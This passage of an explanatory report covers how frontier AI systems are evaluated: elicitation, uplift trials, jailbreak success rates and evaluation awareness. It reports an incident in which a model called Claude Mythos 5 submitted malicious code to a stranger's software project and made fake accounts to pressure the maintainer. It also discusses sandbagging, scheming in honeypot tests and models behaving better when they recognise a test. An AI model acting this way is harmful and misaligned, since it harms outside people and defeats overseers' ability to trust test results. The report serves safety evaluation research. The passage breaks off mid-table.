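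Testers also rarely make enough attempts to rule out occasional success. If a model fails all 12 attempts, the Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 0% to 24%. At 24%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many criminals could afford ten attempts if each cost a few hundred dollars.

The largest errors come from poor elicitation, as Sol's rise from 13% to 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games showed. A failure is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if testers can show that it made a real attempt. A model that refuses every question scores zero, whatever its capabilities. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio therefore tested a special version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, alongside versions with some or all of them (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum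 also advises checking for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately scores low.

Testers should then give the model the tools, time and money that a capable attacker would have, and publish results at several budgets. A fixed budget makes models easier to compare but can hide what they could do with a larger one. For example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate cyber time horizons.

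Records of failed attempts are also useful. If they show that most failures came from a broken tool or a misunderstood instruction, the testers should fix the problem and run the test again. The most convincing evidence of a model's limit comes from people who try hard to raise its score. If a second team with its own software, or extra training on similar tasks, adds almost nothing after weeks of work, the first team's score is probably close to that limit.

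### Safety margins

Even good elicitation can miss capabilities that users discover after release, so developers set warning thresholds below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). The company planned to test after every fourfold increase, so that a model could not cross the whole margin between two tests. Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds" in a similar way.

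The right margin depends on how much a score might later rise with better setups. Suppose experts judge a model dangerous if it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and improved software has typically added 15 points in the year after a model's release. The company should then act when a model scores 45%. But that margin would have been too small for a rise like Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, so a wide margin can't replace serious elicitation.

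A margin also gives developers less time when progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that newer models then surpassed AISI's projections. A developer that had left a margin of one doubling, expecting eight months to prepare its safeguards, would have had less than five.

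### What a virology test leaves out

Testers can simulate a computer attack fairly easily, because the target is a computer system. Nobody can safely stage a biological attack, so testers rely on tasks further removed from the harm. In a typical written virology test, the model reads about a laboratory experiment that went wrong and must identify the likely causes or remedies.

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a similar test, "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", among the safety tests for the company's life-sciences model.

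On a multi-select question, the model has to choose every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a random guess almost always fails, whereas it succeeds a quarter of the time on an ordinary question with four options. But the model still sees the correct statements, which can make a question easier. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), an essay published with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't answer the first question can answer the second.

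Batalis, a biochemist, argues that AI safety tests are experiments and that readers should ask what each one measured and which claims the results support. Some tests, for example, add errors to published laboratory instructions and ask the model to find them. Success is not direct evidence that the model could help someone whose experiment has failed, because the error in the test is always in the text, while the cause of a real failure may be a contaminated bottle or a detail that the user didn't think to mention.

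By this standard, o3's score of 44% supports the claim that it answered this kind of written question better than the experts did. It doesn't show that o3 could carry out the experiments, or that a beginner could obtain the materials and follow its advice. Trials with people are needed to find out whether beginners do better with a model's help. A very low score would have been more informative, because a model that can't recognise the right remedy in a list is unlikely to suggest it unprompted.

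Newer tests fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's list includes an open-ended test about laboratory protocols, with no answer options. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two others. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. In the other, called Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The experimental results come from seven academics who have not yet shared them publicly, so the model can't have seen them in training. But there are only 21 results, so if a model predicted 15 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 50% to 86%, and it might be doing no better than chance.

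SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable in biology, but that its results were mixed compared with earlier models and showed no clear overall improvement. Its hacking ability, however, was far beyond Sol's. One dangerous ability can therefore improve sharply while another barely changes, so each needs its own test.

SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused a set of harmful requests about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused these requests throughout. Readers therefore need to know which version produced a biology result.

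### Why one company's "High" is not another's

After testing, a developer usually summarises its findings as a level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. A buyer might hope to compare such ratings with those of other companies. Three developers' 2025 safety frameworks show why this doesn't work, even for roughly the same danger:

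| Developer and edition | Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them |
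| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

A model that could help a beginner make a known biological agent, but not spread it, could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Anthropic's. OpenAI also compares a model's help with what the tools of 2021 offered. A model that only matched what anyone could get from other AI systems in 2026 might therefore count as "High", although withdrawing it would change little. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, so someone has to judge how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

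The frameworks differ even more on hacking. In 2025, OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" levels for it, while Anthropic promised in its policy to investigate the danger but set no formal threshold. A Claude model could therefore have been better at hacking than a model OpenAI rated "High" and still have had no hacking rating.

Developers choose their own tests and definitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for "High" and "Critical" biological ability, and another company could use different questions, software or pass marks for a similar level. The Frontier Model Forum explains that when a model reaches a level, some companies apply a set list of safeguards, while others make a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

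Even one company's levels are hard to compare across fields. OpenAI defines each field's levels separately, so GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking and "High" rating for biology don't mean that its hacking would do more harm. A higher level also doesn't always mean that the public product is more dangerous. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. At those rates, if people made 1,000 such attempts on each model, Sol would help with 410 and Astra with 85. If 5% of the attacks that Sol helped with succeeded, Astra would cause more successful attacks only if more than about 24% of the attacks it helped with succeeded.

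To compare two developers' models, a tester has to give both the same tasks and put the same effort into eliciting their capabilities, first with the safeguards off and then with them on. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. If it runs them on Zero Energy from the same starting point, their success rates, times and costs will be far easier to compare than the developers' own ratings.

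## How much does a system add to what people can already do?

Tests such as Zero Energy show what a model can do by itself. But many dangers, and most uses that customers pay for, involve a person working with a model, and that person may misunderstand good advice or not need it. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than similar people can do without it.

Suppose 100 beginners try to bake a loaf with a cookbook and the internet, and 20 succeed. Another 100 also have an AI system, and 50 succeed. The uplift, or the difference between the two success rates, is 30 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, which gives 2.5, because ratios allow comparisons between tasks scored in different units. But a ratio can mislead if it is reported without the two rates. Going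 from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold uplift that adds nine successes per thousand attempts, while going from 40% to 60% is a 1.5-fold uplift that adds 200.

If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the system has given people a new ability, but in a small trial the result could also be due to chance.

Uplift is a closer measure of danger or usefulness than a test score, because it leaves out what people could do without the system and counts only help that they manage to use. It doesn't show how many people would attempt a crime or whether safeguards would stop them. Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, AISI means help for people who intend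 harm, and OpenAI has used the word for one model's improvement over another.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system, so that the two groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such trial yet of AI help with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

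The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks they worked with harmless materials and without human guidance on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group of 76 could search the internet, watch videos and read forums. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

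Active Site registered its plan before the work began, which made it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. It also chose its statistical analysis before learning who was in which group. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because two couriers had collected the samples and shuffled the groups' samples together.

Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis of all five tasks together and estimated an uplift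 of 1.42 on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outsiders also overestimated the participants. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the results. The forecasts were 12% and 27%.

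### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenges some readers' view that the result proved laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. It draws on an analysis of participants' conversations and notebooks. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original figures.

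Much of the wrong advice in the trial came from models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Even GPT-5, which they had for only the last two weeks, scores 16 points below GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trial is therefore poor evidence of what beginners could do with today's models, but its control group is still useful evidence of what they can do without AI.

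Beginners gained far more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models of the same generation as Active Site's were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had results from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. This trial also had weaknesses, since ten of the novices did most of the written work and a few found some of the test questions online. Still, the contrast with Active Site's result suggests that AI can help novices much less in a laboratory than on written problems.

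### What can distort a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists dozens of threats to such trials, many of them familiar from medicine and psychology. These are among the ones that matter most for uplift:

| Problem | Example | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | People in the control group secretly use AI | Too small |
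| Demoralisation | People without AI lose heart and try less | Too large |
| Rivalry | People without AI work harder to prove themselves | Too small |
| Unequal conditions | The AI group also gets extra training | Too large |
| Dropout | The weakest people in the control group leave | Too small |
| Changing models | The developer updates the model during the trial | A mixture of two systems' effects |

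When the weakest members of the control group drop out, the group looks better than it should, which makes AI look less helpful. The guide says instead that this dropout would inflate the effect of AI.

Active Site dealt with several of these problems. It gave everyone the same four-hour introduction to AI before forming the groups, and it counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. However, Active Site added new models during the study as companies released them.

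A trial that avoids all these problems can still measure the wrong thing. If researchers judge writing by its length, a system that makes people wordier will seem to make them better writers. Results from students doing short exercises also may not hold for professionals working on a month-long project.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's trials of software developers show how a sound design can stop working as AI improves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers mattered much less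 than they would in a trial that assigned each person to one group.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, so a company can't rely on asking its staff whether a tool makes them faster. The developers worked on large projects they already knew well and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have far shorter time horizons than newer models.

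METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

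Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, so it would save 20 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial to do them with AI, the trial will find no saving, however many such developers it includes. Another difficulty was that some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR's ideas for future studies include shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

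### The case for routine trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure harmful uplift as regularly as they now report benchmark scores. Companies' safety frameworks already define dangerous levels by how much a model would help someone, but most of the companies' tests examine the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks. Several had ten people or fewer in each group, four did not state their sample size, and only one published its data.

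They recommend testing people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. Testing the system alone shows whether it does better without them. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often outperformed novices using them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the same models better.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. The guide to randomised trials recommends a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% but want at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their argument is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because the company can tighten its safeguards after a positive result and run a second trial. A seller who claims that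 a product makes workers faster should have to meet the stricter threshold.

Dangerous tasks are hard to study ethically because a successful trial would teach people to do harm. Trials therefore need proxy tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check that uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. That check can't include the dangerous task itself, so some doubt will always remain about whether the results apply to it.

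Paid beginners may also be poor stand-ins for determined attackers. Active Site's participants couldn't study at home or ask a friend for help, while a real group might spend a year on the task and include a trained biologist. But Active Site also gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, which attackers would have to find or build. Nobody knows which difference matters more. Trials with teams of experts would help, but experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

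Time is a bigger obstacle to large trials than cost. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people behind it, which is less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. But the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. The post proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. The post acknowledges that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

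Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift of a new model that hasn't been tested in a trial from its benchmark scores, based on how the two were related in past trials. So far there are few trials to learn from, and the difference between the laboratory and computer results shows that the relationship depends heavily on the task.

### Two systems in one trial

Suppose the company wants to know whether model B would help beginners more than model A does. In a single trial, it can compare the people using A directly with those using B, and use a shared control group to measure how much each model adds. If it instead compared A's uplift in one trial with B's in another, the participants would differ, and perhaps the tasks would too. Even if the two trials had the same design, chance differences between their control groups would add to the error, and each group would need about twice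 as many people to give an equally precise answer.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²,

where p and q are the success rates in the two groups. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the researchers test for a difference in one direction, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

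| Comparison | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's original plan | 18.8% and 40.4% | 72 |
| No AI and model A | 5% and 10% | 471 |
| Model A and model B | 10% and 15% | 745 |
| Two closer rivals | 10% and 12% | 4,188 |

For Active Site's plan, the formula gives nearly the same answer as Active Site's own calculation, which was about 75. To compare A with B, and A with no AI, the company would need about 1,960 people, almost 13 times as many as Active Site recruited. At Active Site's average cost per person, the trial would cost about $24 million, although the true figure should be lower because many costs do not grow with the number of people. Dividing Active Site's 153 participants among more models would weaken every comparison. The METR post says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, but this is true only of organising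 the trial.

Separate results are easy to read too much into when systems haven't been compared directly. According to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on planning how to acquire biological weapons. Only the Opus 4 figure was statistically significant, but the gap between 2.5 and 1.7 could still be due to chance, so these results don't show that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did.

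Trials are much easier when the tasks are short and harmless. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 673 IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools and found that access to AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. Researchers can also learn more from each participant by measuring time taken or partial progress. For example, Active Site tracked 22 steps within its tasks, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

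METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants couldn't hold back a favourite task, and none had to work without AI, but the lack of an unaided group means the pilot can't show how much either model adds to what people could already do.

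## Does a lower rate of harmful behaviour mean a safer system?

Active Site's trial used models without their usual filters. In a released product, the danger also depends on how often people can get the system to break its rules and how often it causes harm that nobody asked for. Suppose the company's staff make forbidden requests of both models, and A complies with 10% and B with 4%. They also give both models staged jobs, and A bypasses a security control in 3% and B in 1%. B looks safer in both tests, but its lower percentages could also come from easier tests, a judge's mistakes or B's ability to tell that it is being tested.

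### Attack success rates

An attack success rate measures how often attempts to make a system break its rules succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A rate has a clear meaning only if the tester states which harmful goals the attackers have, what they are allowed to do (including how many times they may try) and what counts as success.

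Suppose a model has a 2% chance of complying each time someone makes a forbidden request. Someone who makes the request 50 times, with independent results, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). One tester could therefore report 2% and another 64% for the same model. Readers can't convert one figure into the other, because an average of 2% can arise in different ways:

| How the 2% arises | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 50 attempts |
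|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 10% |
| One request in 50 always works, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Which of two models is safer can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose model A is like the first row, and model B always complies with one request in 20 and never with the rest. A is safer against a single attempt, which succeeds 2% of the time with A and 5% with B. But over 50 attempts at the same request, the chance of at least one success rises to 64% for A and stays at 5% for B, so B is safer.

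This problem affects published results. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for the new method, but used a single answer for the old one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also made undisguised requests to a different model 50 times each, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. In another study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model.

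Some of the "harmful" requests in these tests are harmless. One set of 160 requests includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high rate of "harmful" behaviour on such a set may only show that a model answers ordinary questions.

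Mistakes by the judge can also make the measured rates of two equally safe systems differ. Suppose A and B both give harmful answers to half of all requests, and an AI judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, A's measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of B's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, B's measured rate is 60%. In one study, judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

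A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

This gives 50% for both models in the example. People have to check a sample of each model's answers separately to find the error rates, because the judge's overall accuracy would look the same for both.

### Conduct depends on the situation

An attacker can look for the requests that work best, but a system's own behaviour matters in whatever situations arise in use. Its propensity to misbehave is therefore a rate across those situations, and the overall rate depends on how common each kind of situation is.

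Suppose A bypasses a security control in 0.1% of ordinary jobs, and in 20% of jobs where the control stops it from finishing. B does so in 0.5% of ordinary jobs and 2% of blocked ones:

| Share of jobs that are blocked | A's overall rate | B's overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.52% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.65% |

A is safer than B if fewer than about 2% of jobs are blocked, and less safe if more are. Nobody knows what share of jobs will be blocked for a model that isn't yet in use. The company could count blocked jobs in its records of A, but customers may give B harder work.

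A serious incident in July 2026 shows how much one model's rate of harmful behaviour can vary. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models with internet access, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

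AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations, where the model's actions could not affect anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of experiment. In one, the researchers gave models 100 invented hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts. In the other, they restarted the real run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work.

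| Situation | What the testers counted | Mythos 5's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original challenge, with real internet access | Any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| 100 simulated challenges | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Replay with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test | Continuing the attack | 25 of 25 |
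| The same replay with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continuing the attack | 3 of 25 |

Part of the variation arises because the rows count somewhat different things. But the last two rows differ only in the added section, which cut the rate from 100% to 12%. When asked directly in the third situation, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would harm a real person, so its answers to questions about its conduct were a poor guide to what it did.

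Other research finds similar swings. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of new papers, mentions a study in which one change to the software around a model raised its rate of scheming (covertly working towards its own goal) from 0% to 59%. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* hid honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, in four real software projects and gave models a goal that conflicted with their task. Scheming rates depended strongly on whether the model had such a goal, how serious the threat to it was and how broad the task was, while urgency made little difference. The content of the goal mattered less, since even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming.

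A developer can get closer to the right mix of requests by using records of real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI took conversations from a recent product, removed identifying details and used them to simulate how people would use a new model. The resulting rate reflects what people ask for, though it may miss new uses and rare emergencies. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share private conversations, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the developer, and outsiders can seldom check the results.

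### How much do zero failures prove?

If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials and a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials. At a rate of one in a million, an agent that does a million jobs a day would still fail about once a day.

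Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's simulated challenges. The runs may not have been independent, because each of the 100 challenges was run three times. If the three runs of a challenge always turned out alike, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as 100, and the upper bound on Opus 5.5's attack rate would be 3% instead of 1%. Mythos 5.1 attacked once in its 300 runs (0.3%), so the results don't show which of the two is safer.

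Comparing two low rates takes even more data than bounding one. Suppose model A fails once in 10,000 jobs and model B once in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the company would need about 470,000 trials of each model. It could ask that many short questions, but it probably couldn't run that many hacking challenges lasting several hours each.

The bounds also apply only to situations like those in the test. If a model recognises the trials as tests, even three million of them would provide little evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its work is real.

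### Models that recognise a test

Many drivers slow down for speed cameras, so a camera's records are a poor guide to how fast people drive elsewhere. Tests of AI models have a similar problem if models can tell that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot, a situation set up to tempt the model into misbehaving.

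Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of task completion may ignore a warning it would have heeded in real use.

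AISI therefore distinguishes two beliefs that could distort the measured rate in opposite directions. A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects to hurt nobody, which would make the rate too high. It may also hold back because it thinks someone is testing its conduct, which would make the rate too low.

Differences in how often models recognise tests can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of test runs and cannot recognise tests, while model B misbehaves in 4% but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If B recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 8% of the others and is still safer than A. If B recognises 95% of the tests, it misbehaves in 80% of the others, and A is far safer.

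### Why did newer Claude models attack less?

AISI's simulated challenges produced very different results for eight models:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
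| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore attack. Opus 4.8's measured attack rate may be too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

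Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. They also raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's training may have improved their conduct, or they may have become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

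Researchers could separate the explanations by looking only at runs in which a newer model showed no suspicion of being tested. If Opus 5.5 attacked in none of 100 independent runs of this kind, its attack rate when unsuspecting would probably be below 3%. That would be strong evidence of an improvement on Mythos 5's 60%. If there were only six such runs, again with no attacks, the rate could be as high as 39%. This check relies on the models' written reasoning, and a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

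Testers can also change what a model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative study posted on LessWrong, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

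Fable 5.2 cheated less even without the line. Better training could explain this, but the model may already have detected a possible trap. With the line, the gap between the two models doubled from 23 points to 46. Fable 5.2 still exploited real scoring flaws in a task that wasn't a honeypot, which suggests that some of its improvement is specific to obvious traps.

Testers with access to a model's internal workings can suppress the signals associated with being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one such signal moderately increased a Claude model's misbehaviour. Suppressing others had much less effect, as did random changes made for comparison. If a newer model's attack rate stayed near zero with these signals suppressed, better alignment would be a likelier explanation than the model recognising the test.

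Developers could report such results routinely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), written by an outside reader, examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the report contains almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

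The best evidence would come from real use, where a model is less likely to treat a task as a test. A company could count unauthorised actions per million similar jobs for the old and new models. This would measure the models' behaviour more directly, but only after customers or staff had faced the risk.

### How strong is the evidence on loss of control?

The most serious worry about AI systems' conduct is that developers will lose control of them. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They focus on systems that would resist correction, and review 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself without help.

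Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote and turned the ratings into a judgement:

| Ratings of the study | Judgement |
|---|---|
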